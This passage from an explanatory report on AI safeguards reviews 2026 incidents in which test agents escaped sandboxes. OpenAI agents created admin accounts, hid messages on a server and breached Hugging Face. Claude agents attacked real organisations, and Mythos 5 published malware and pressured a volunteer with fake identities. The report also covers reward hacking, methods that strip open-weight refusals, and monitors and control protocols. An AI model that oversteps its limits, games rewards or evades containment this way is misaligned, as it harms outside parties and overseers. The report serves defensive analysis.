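Training probably made the agents better at this. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards after breaking into off-limits parts of their environment. One agent copied the hidden program it was meant to recreate and received full credit. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one training run. Later agents that had never seen a note from the earlier ones thus also learned to probe from the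 rewards.

### OpenAI's remedies

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the test environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of the incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported.

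The new design is meant to protect each security goal with several overlapping, independent controls. In the old design, the ban on internet access and the separation between agents both relied on Artifactory, so flaws and loose permissions in that one program could defeat both. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding machines have separate network restrictions, and a compromised service should not be able to change either set.

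OpenAI argues that attackers then have to defeat the full set of controls at once. This is too optimistic if attackers can work on the controls one at a time and keep their progress, as the STACK attack did with layers of filters and these agents did with networks and credentials. Independent controls help most when an attempt to defeat any one of them alerts someone who can stop the attacker before it reaches the next. OpenAI is adding detectors for attempts to get around its network limits and decoys that reveal intruders.

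High-risk tests lose all direct and indirect internet access except through a service that supplies stored copies of web material. Live fetching for other research needs case-by-case approval. In May, agents had used a similar OpenAI service to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to the wider internet. A service that only returns stored copies is much closer to having no internet access than one that forwards requests, but agents can still reach it and search its software for flaws.

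OpenAI's new rule for alerts deals most directly with what went wrong in June. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe. The response may still be too slow, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. On 11 July, agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first got a server to disclose its secrets. OpenAI is working on systems that end a test automatically if nobody responds.

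OpenAI's changes to training aim to reduce the number of attempts. It is rewarding models for saying that a task is broken or for stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Checking that tasks are solvable would help too, though OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to catch every fault.

### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The runs took place in an environment provided by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had an internet connection, although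 Claude had been told that it had none.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case in August. Its models had attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, also in an environment run by Irregular. According to Axios, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a different kind of case, in which AISI says no agent escaped its sandbox. Its testers had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

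| Test | How agents reached the internet | Most serious action | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Unknown flaws in a permitted server | Breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced an internal alert to its agents |
| Irregular's, with Anthropic's models | Connection left open by mistake | Access to a company's database holding several hundred rows of real data | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
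| Irregular's, with OpenAI's models | Connection left open by mistake | Break-in at a real website | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| AISI's | Access that testers had allowed | Attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert |

In AISI's most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. But Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, as US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company.

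AISI's rate of about one run in twelve is not comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because all of AISI's runs had open internet access and a very hard task, and AISI counted lesser actions such as registering accounts with outside services. The rate also differed by model, with unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public, so agents built by competing companies can pass on their progress without planning to.

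### How much misconfiguration explains

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test setup rather than the model's conduct. Claude reached the internet because everyone involved believed that the environment had no connection, and nobody had checked. Testing the connection before each run would have taken little effort and would probably have prevented all three incidents. Claude also had some reason to think that the systems it found were part of the exercise.

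The explanation is weaker for what the models did next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs that affected one company, and it did not stop in any of them. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had reasoned correctly that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, before persuading itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest, unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic has since revised its view. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

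Misconfiguration explains even less of the AISI case. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that a model with safety training would not need that instruction.

Configuration mistakes at OpenAI, particularly the shared login and the unpatched kernel, helped the agents. But the server was working as OpenAI intended, and the agents got through by finding previously unknown flaws. Correct settings would not have been enough, because OpenAI had wrongly assumed that a complicated program could contain models it was testing for their ability to break programs.

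These tests are especially hard to contain because developers have to switch off other safeguards to learn what a model can do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic has since resumed both with added controls. OpenAI plans to give outside testers recommended controls for high-risk work. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building network controls that would let an agent download its tools but not contact anyone else. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a test, because in several of its cases only a stranger's caution had prevented harm.

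## Open-weight models: safeguards without an operator

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could stop all use of the research model responsible because it ran only on machines OpenAI controlled. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, lose that option when they publish the parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the loss permanent because copies can spread to private systems that nobody monitors. The table shows what happens to each safeguard.

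| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Attackers can try to talk the model out of them | Attackers can also alter the model to remove them |
| Classifiers | Screen every request | Work only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
| Rate limits | Cap each account | Only the available hardware limits use |
| Monitoring | The developer can search its records for attacks | The developer sees nothing |
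| Bans and identity checks | Determine who can use the model | There is no account to close |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Reach every user | Old copies keep working |

Many people use open models through a hosted service, whose operator can still apply all of these safeguards. But an attacker can run a private copy instead. Any remaining protection must then come from the weights, the licence, or physical and legal obstacles to the harm itself.

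In July 2026 Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence will hardly deter a criminal who already plans to break into computers, though it can restrain a company with assets and a reputation to lose. Export controls can prevent a release, but they cannot recall weights that are already public. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that China proposed controls in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

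A model's size is also an obstacle to attackers. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, though an attacker can rent larger machines. Other obstacles remain whichever model an attacker uses. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, and a patched software flaw stays patched.

### Filters that a user can leave out

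In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested filters placed around two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their layered defence adds safety instructions to every request, then has the model reread its own answer in a separate context before releasing it. They tried 300 harmful requests, first with fixed prompts and then with an attacking model that could make up to ten attempts at each.

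| | Fixed prompts succeed | Up to ten attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama, no defence | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama, layered defence | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the model's answers. In a sample of 100 requests against the layered defence, an attacker who never saw the answers succeeded on 41, while one who saw them succeeded on 48. The attacks also took little compute, about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card.

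The defence still helps a company that builds a chatbot on one of these models, although it also refuses more harmless requests. On harmless prompts worded to look harmful, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Someone who runs Qwen privately can leave the filters out, so that only the model's own refusals remain. The attacker's success rate then rises from 45.0% to 74.3% without any new jailbreak.

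### Refusals that stay in the weights

After refusal training, a model's weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses. Several research groups have tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) retested two of these methods, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training so that the model keeps refusing after someone fine-tunes it to cause harm. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

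Both methods assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model, but Kuo and colleagues used simpler attacks without fine-tuning. These raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. On one test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SEAM let through 73% of harmful requests and TAR 26%. Their own improvement reduced attack success by only 10–20%.

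Broader tests show the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, five of them with added defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while reducing the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, which an attacker with a private copy could also do.

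Larger models are no safer by default. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Moonshot's October successor to Kimi K3 in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and on up to 99.4% under a simple jailbreak. By comparison, the UK institute's experts needed hours to find universal jailbreaks for some leading hosted models.

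### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model cannot reveal what it never learned, even when its refusals fail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the text. For the others, the researchers filtered out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, such as work on altering dangerous viruses.

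The filter began with a list of keywords taken from 24,453 biology documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded any document that contained at least two of the keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version sent flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which kept many harmless ones and reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

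The filtered models scored close to chance when judging answers to questions about dangerous biology without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But these were small models answering short questions, so the results are weak evidence of how much the discarded text would matter to a working virologist.

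The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models had learned some of it but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, often within a few dozen.

This is the best published result for a durable safeguard, but the attack was small. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost $136 at an illustrative $4 per processor-hour. The attack text was about 1/1,800 the size of the model's training text. The experiment did not establish how much more training would restore the missing knowledge.

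Filtering the training data failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. A second method, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, and models protected this way resisted the same attack. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

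In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered less, because anyone who could find the right paper could read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, writing on the forum LessWrong that the paper may have "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He now uses Claude agents around the clock to automate his experiments and finds them a great help even though he can program. An agent can both summarise a paper and do the work it describes, so access to the paper is no longer a good measure of what an attacker can already do.

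Filtering out knowledge is much stronger friction than refusals, because the model has no stored answer to release. It still falls short of hard enforcement, because whoever holds the weights can put the knowledge back. A commenter on O'Brien's work added that a capable model might reconstruct missing facts from general chemistry and physics. Removing that general knowledge too would make the model much less useful.

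### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of it that an outsider could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who has a seven-figure dollar computing budget but could not train such a model from scratch. At $4 per processor-hour, $1 million would pay for more than 7,000 runs like the one in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment.

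The researchers reduced refusals of harmful requests to nearly 0% while preserving general ability. They then trained the model further in biology, using web browsing and expert material, and in hacking, using security competition problems. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every measure except one, where it scored a point higher. It roughly matched o3 on outside biology tests.

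OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

The model's refusals had failed completely, so the safety of releasing it depended on its limited abilities. An assessment of those abilities can go out of date, because the weights stay public while attackers get better training methods and agents to use with them. The comparison with other open models can also hide a large total increase in risk if every developer releases a model slightly better than the last and each release adds only a little.

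OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This suggests a filter must remove nearly all the relevant text to have much effect, as the filter in *Deep Ignorance* did.

### Moonshot's reduction of hacking skills

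Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne, it removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming data. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, though K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3.

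The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but this is a small obstacle to an attacker who can retry. If attempts were independent, a second try would raise the success rate from 81.0% to 96.4%. The model probably cannot complete some tasks in any number of attempts, so the real gain would be smaller.

The filtering may also have come too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes in later training. If so, whatever the base model had learned about hacking was already in the weights. Filtering cannot remove everything either, because a model that can find and repair a bug has much of the skill needed to exploit it.

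### Private attempts and shared copies

An automated search on a private copy of a model produces no flags for an operator to act on, unlike a search against a hosted classifier. The attacker can also rewind, restart or run a thousand copies at once. In the earlier worked example, bans on accounts that cost $1,000 each added $51,000 to the cost of a success. An attacker with a downloaded model has no accounts to replace and pays only for the attempts.

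Those attempts are also often cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. These figures are for hosted use, and running an open model on an attacker's own hardware may cost more or less. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, but a few retries got past the refusals.

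An attacker can also share the altered model. If removing a safeguard cost $1 million and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $100 per person, and none of them would need the original attacker's skills. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Developers can't disable these copies after discovering them, as they could block a jailbreak on a model they host.

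### The gap between open and closed models

The abilities of closed models give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The UK AI Security Institute has put the overall gap between them at four to eight months, and its cyber tests provide more recent figures.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
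| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated corporate network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months to the release of the weights |

AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The last row comes from its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Mythos 5.

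Progress between releases was uneven. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that Kimi K3 came close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in hacking and mathematics. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. K3.1 Pro's results on simulated networks do not show whether it has caught up at building exploits.

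By November, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of the institute's simulated networks, without Anthropic's vetting or classifiers. Hosted safeguards therefore kept this level of ability away from the general public for about five months. The delay helps organisations much less if they are slow to install patches released in the meantime.

### The case for open release

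Open models help defenders whom hosted services exclude, such as independent researchers who cannot apply for Anthropic's exploit-development tier. Someone running an open model needs nobody's approval and can examine a client's unpatched flaws without sending details of them to an AI company. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The low prices that help attackers also make these checks affordable.

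AISI adds that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model its users have downloaded. A government order like the one that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June would leave downloaded copies running for both honest and dishonest users. Open releases also give customers an alternative to a few American companies, which puts downward pressure on prices.

Safety research depends on open weights too. Kuo, Hossain, Bayoumi and their colleagues could test their defences because they could download and alter models. O'Brien still values open models for independent safety research, because researchers can study them and also use them for labour if access to commercial models becomes scarce. He expects aggressive filtering to stop being enough as models improve, and wants open-model developers to invest immediately in stronger safeguards against tampering.

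Most of these benefits don't require openly releasing models with the newest hacking abilities. Researchers can study tampering on small models, and a hospital that needs private text processing doesn't need a model that can write exploits. The argument for release is strongest when an equally capable open model already exists, and weakest when the new model would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time.

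Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. That means comparing a release with the best model anywhere, including models that only vetted customers can use. Kimi K3.1 Pro can meet this standard and still give everyone abilities that Anthropic had restricted. A stricter standard would compare each release with what the public can already use without safeguards.

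## How the safeguards compare

An attacker pays only for the attempts when the model is downloaded, but must also replace banned accounts when it is hosted. The other safeguards differ in similar ways, and the table sorts them by what they rely on and what happens when attempts become cheap. Most products combine several kinds of protection, so the label after each name gives only the main one.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What cheap repetition does | How it fails | What strengthens it |
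|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (friction) | The model's trained judgment | Finds a wording, or a lucky run, that gets an answer | Jailbreaks, or the same request sent again | Further training, and a cost for each failed try |
| Classifiers (friction) | Another model's learned judgment | Searches out harmful texts that the classifier allows | A jailbreak that works on many requests | A wide safety margin, and monitoring that ends the search early |
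| Rate limits (friction against anyone with many accounts) | A count kept on the developer's servers | Nothing on one account, but extra accounts raise the total | An operator opens thousands of accounts | Expensive accounts, and shared limits for linked ones |
| Bans (detection and response) | Noticing misuse, and the price of a new account | Uses up accounts | Cheap replacements, or a ban that comes too late | Linking accounts, and verifying identities |
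| Identity checks (friction) | A judgment about documents and people | Lets a fraudster submit identities until one passes | Forged, stolen or borrowed identities | Waiting periods, secure login, and small named teams |
| Monitoring (detection and response) | Someone who notices and acts | Leaves more evidence, but also more alerts to read | A missed alert, or one that staff do not act on | A rule that a serious alert stops the activity |
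| Fixed permissions (hard enforcement) | A rule checked outside the model | Nothing to the rule, but helps find exceptions | A permitted action that does harm, or a mislabelled source | Short lists of allowed actions, with few exceptions |
| Sandboxes (hard enforcement) | Isolation software and missing connections | Searches the software for flaws | An unknown flaw, or a connection left open | Less software within reach, prompt repairs, and a clean start for each run |
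| Withheld access (hard enforcement) | Weights that stay on the developer's machines | Nothing through prompts, but helps in stealing a login | An insider or supplier, or a rival's open release | Few users, and repairs made during the delay |
| Safeguards in open weights (friction) | What training put into the model or left out | Lets an attacker alter a private copy until something works | One person removes the safeguard and shares the result | Thorough filtering of training data |
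| Control protocols (a mixture) | Permission limits, approvals and a monitor | Finds the monitor's mistakes and tires the people who approve | The monitor misses a harmful act that the limits allow | Fewer actions that depend on anyone's judgment |

### Fixed rules and the judgments behind them

Some fixed rules only enforce a judgment made by a person or a model. Fable 5's fallback depends on a classifier's judgment, and access to red-team tools depends on a reviewer's. These rules resist repeated attempts only as well as the judgment does. Rules hold up better when they depend on something that needs no judgment, such as a list of addresses or a session token.

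When hard enforcement failed, the attacker often used a route the designers had left open on purpose. Claude Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers, OpenAI's test agents needed software packages, and CaMeL's cooperating agents needed to pass one another instructions. Closing these routes would have stopped the attacks but also kept the systems from working as intended, so the repairs narrowed the routes instead. Hard enforcement therefore makes systems less useful, much as classifiers do when they refuse harmless requests.

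When attempts cost almost nothing and the operator catches far more of them than succeed, the earlier formula for an attacker who faces bans simplifies to a cost per success of roughly a × d/p, where a is the price of an account, d the chance of detection per attempt and p the chance of success. Halving p, doubling d or doubling a has about the same effect. In the worked example with $1,000 accounts, each change would raise the cost from about $51,000 to just over $100,000. A developer may be able to double the price of an account even if it cannot make its classifier twice as accurate.

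Bans take away accounts but not what attackers have learned, so an operator also has to retrain classifiers on known jailbreaks, replace stolen credentials and wipe shared servers.

### Control protocols

Companies may want to use an AI agent even though they cannot be sure it will behave. A control protocol is a set of limits, checks and approvals meant to keep the agent safe even if it is not trustworthy. Here the possible attacker is the agent itself. The underlying approach is to assume that the model will misbehave and try to limit the damage, which Rescorla (2026) describes as current best practice in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*.

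Limits on permissions are hard enforcement, because an agent without payment credentials cannot pay anyone, whatever it intends. Required approvals are also enforcement, but their effectiveness depends on the approver's judgment. A monitor, often another AI model, reviews the agent's behaviour and will sometimes misjudge it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

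A monitor has more chances to catch an attack that takes more steps. Suppose it catches each harmful step with an independent probability of 30%. An agent that needs ten harmful steps has about a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one that needs a single step has a 70% chance. If the monitor has a blind spot that covers the whole attack, though, a ten-step attack may be no easier to catch than a one-step attack. Permission limits and approvals are therefore most valuable for actions that could do serious, irreversible damage at once.

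AISI now combines enforcement with monitoring in its hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October AISI had set up its planned internet controls and live monitoring and could resume most of its evaluations.

### The Frontier Model Forum's grouping

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts safeguards differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) divides them into five groups:

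- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when it works on its own.
- Detection and intervention uses classifiers, probes and human reviewers to find harmful use and respond to it.
- Access control governs who can use a model, which abilities they get and what the model itself can reach.
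- Supporting ecosystem measures help others defend themselves, for example through better screening of DNA orders.

Grouping safeguards by where they belong in a model's development and use helps with planning and dividing up the work, but it does not show how well each safeguard will withstand repeated attempts. The access control group includes both identity checks, which are friction, and permissions and sandboxes, which are hard enforcement. The detection group likewise includes both learned classifiers and fixed pattern-matching tools.

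A developer could therefore combine filtered training data, refusals, a classifier and identity checks, one safeguard from each of the first four groups, and still rely entirely on friction. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using several layers of protection and testing them both separately and together. Sorting the layers by how they respond to repeated attempts is also useful because it shows whether all of them would weaken at once if attempts took less effort.

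The Forum considers attackers' effort when discussing the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. It suggests combining measurements of how hard the safeguards are to get around with experts' estimates of attackers' resources and persistence. It also notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have.

### Is all security a matter of cost?

Someone could object that hard enforcement is only friction that takes more effort to overcome. Encryption seems to support this view, because anyone who tried every possible key would eventually find the right one.

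The important difference between the safeguards is how quickly the attacker's work grows. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If guessing became a thousand times faster, the defender could make the search take as long as before, with almost no extra work, by adding ten bits to the key, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

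Each bit added to a cryptographic key doubles the work needed to guess it, and automation cannot keep up with that growth. A classifier has no equivalent of a longer key. If each attempt to get past it takes a thousandth of the work, so does each success, and the developer has no easy way to make the classifier a thousand times more accurate. Attackers can therefore use automation to do the work that a classifier demands of them.

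With a missing network connection, the attacker's cost is that of finding a defect or another route, which automation does reduce.

Encryption also depends on the assumption that nobody knows a better attack than guessing the key, which would take 2¹²⁸ guesses. For most encryption in everyday use, nobody has proved that a better attack is impossible. In November 2026, an AI system weakened one such assumption.

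The assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Certain lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have built new systems on these problems. NIST, the US standards agency, has standardised two systems that use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

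Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new quantum attack on some problems of this kind, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a lattice with a fixed number of components of size n, the running time is n raised to a multiple of log n.

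A simplified version shows how much slower this growth is. If the multiple were exactly one and the logarithm were to base two, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of operations from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an attack that took 2ⁿ operations would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The actual attack needs vastly more operations than the simplified version. According to CIRG, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks would take far less computation, but they too are well beyond practical reach.

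The standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components, so the attack's advantage at larger n does not apply to them directly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

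The cryptographers expect the attack to improve, but it is not yet clear whether improved versions will require less computation against the real standards. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. But CIRG mentions separate, slightly faster attacks using ordinary computers that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

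If a practical attack appeared, every system that relies on the broken assumption would lose its protection at once. The panel therefore recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly. It also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support. These measures reduce the damage if an assumption fails, but they do not make any single assumption safer.

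### Can friction buy enough time?

A second objection is that friction can be good enough even if attackers eventually get past it, because delay gives the operator time to respond. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could test this. Their imaginary developer wants to keep the expected harm from novices below a set limit. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and must spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm for it to count as an attempt. The method has five steps:

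1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. Paid testers try to get past the safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent, and gives partial credit for partly useful answers.
3. The developer does not ban these testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds the time it would take to get a new account. Another team measures that time by trying to evade the identity checks.
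4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.
5. A risk model compares this delay with how long novices are willing to keep trying.

The last step needs a few more estimates. If a novice with an unrestricted model makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards increase this to r/Q + E(r) days. The calculation assumes that safeguards delay the novice but don't change the chance that r requests lead to success.

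If people make *a* attempts in a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected harm for that year is *R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The risk the model adds is *R* minus the harm expected if the developer had not released the model.

In an invented example, ten novices a year try to cause harm with an unrestricted model, and each has a 10% chance of success if they persist for 20 days. They all persist for at least two weeks and then give up at a constant rate, after another 30 days on average. About 82% persist for 20 days, so the expected number of successes is 0.82 a year. Safeguards that add 100 days reduce this to 0.03, because only about 3% of novices persist for 120 days.

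If automation then cuts the added delay from 100 days to ten, 59% of novices last long enough, and expected successes rise to 0.59 a year. The effort of getting past the safeguards falls by a factor of ten, but the risk rises by a factor of twenty. The size of this increase depends on how many people were willing to spend 30 days but not 120.

Automation changes several of the model's inputs:

- E(r) falls when a program does the searching, and hours become a poorer measure of the attacker's effort.
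- Q can rise. The example relies on an expert judgment that novices would not benefit from more than three answers a day, but an agent that acts on the answers could use many more.
- The chance of success with an unrestricted model can rise if agents do work that used to require skill.
- The number of attempts may increase as the task becomes easier.
- The time lost to a ban falls if software can open new accounts.

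The damage from each successful attack need not change, though better agents might increase it too. Developers can keep their estimate of attackers' effort current by giving testers the same tools attackers have. Clymer and colleagues already let their testers use other AI models, buy jailbreaks and spend a cash budget. A developer that tested its safeguards only with people typing prompts by hand would overestimate its protection.

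Developers can also use the model to test whether they would respond in time. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit. The imaginary developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, so it responds in time. One month is enough because each novice needs a long time to do harm and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more people. If there were more attempts, or faster ones, a month might be too long.

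Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to harms that take few requests or only a few days. Some cyberattacks fit that description. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, far less than the hypothetical developer's month. The researchers also call their risk model a toy with very uncertain inputs. It is more useful for showing which estimates a decision depends on than for producing a precise number.

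Friction can therefore give defenders useful time against slow attacks, if someone is watching and can respond before the attacker finishes. Against fast attacks, the response has to be automatic, or hard enforcement has to limit the damage.

### Defenders automate too

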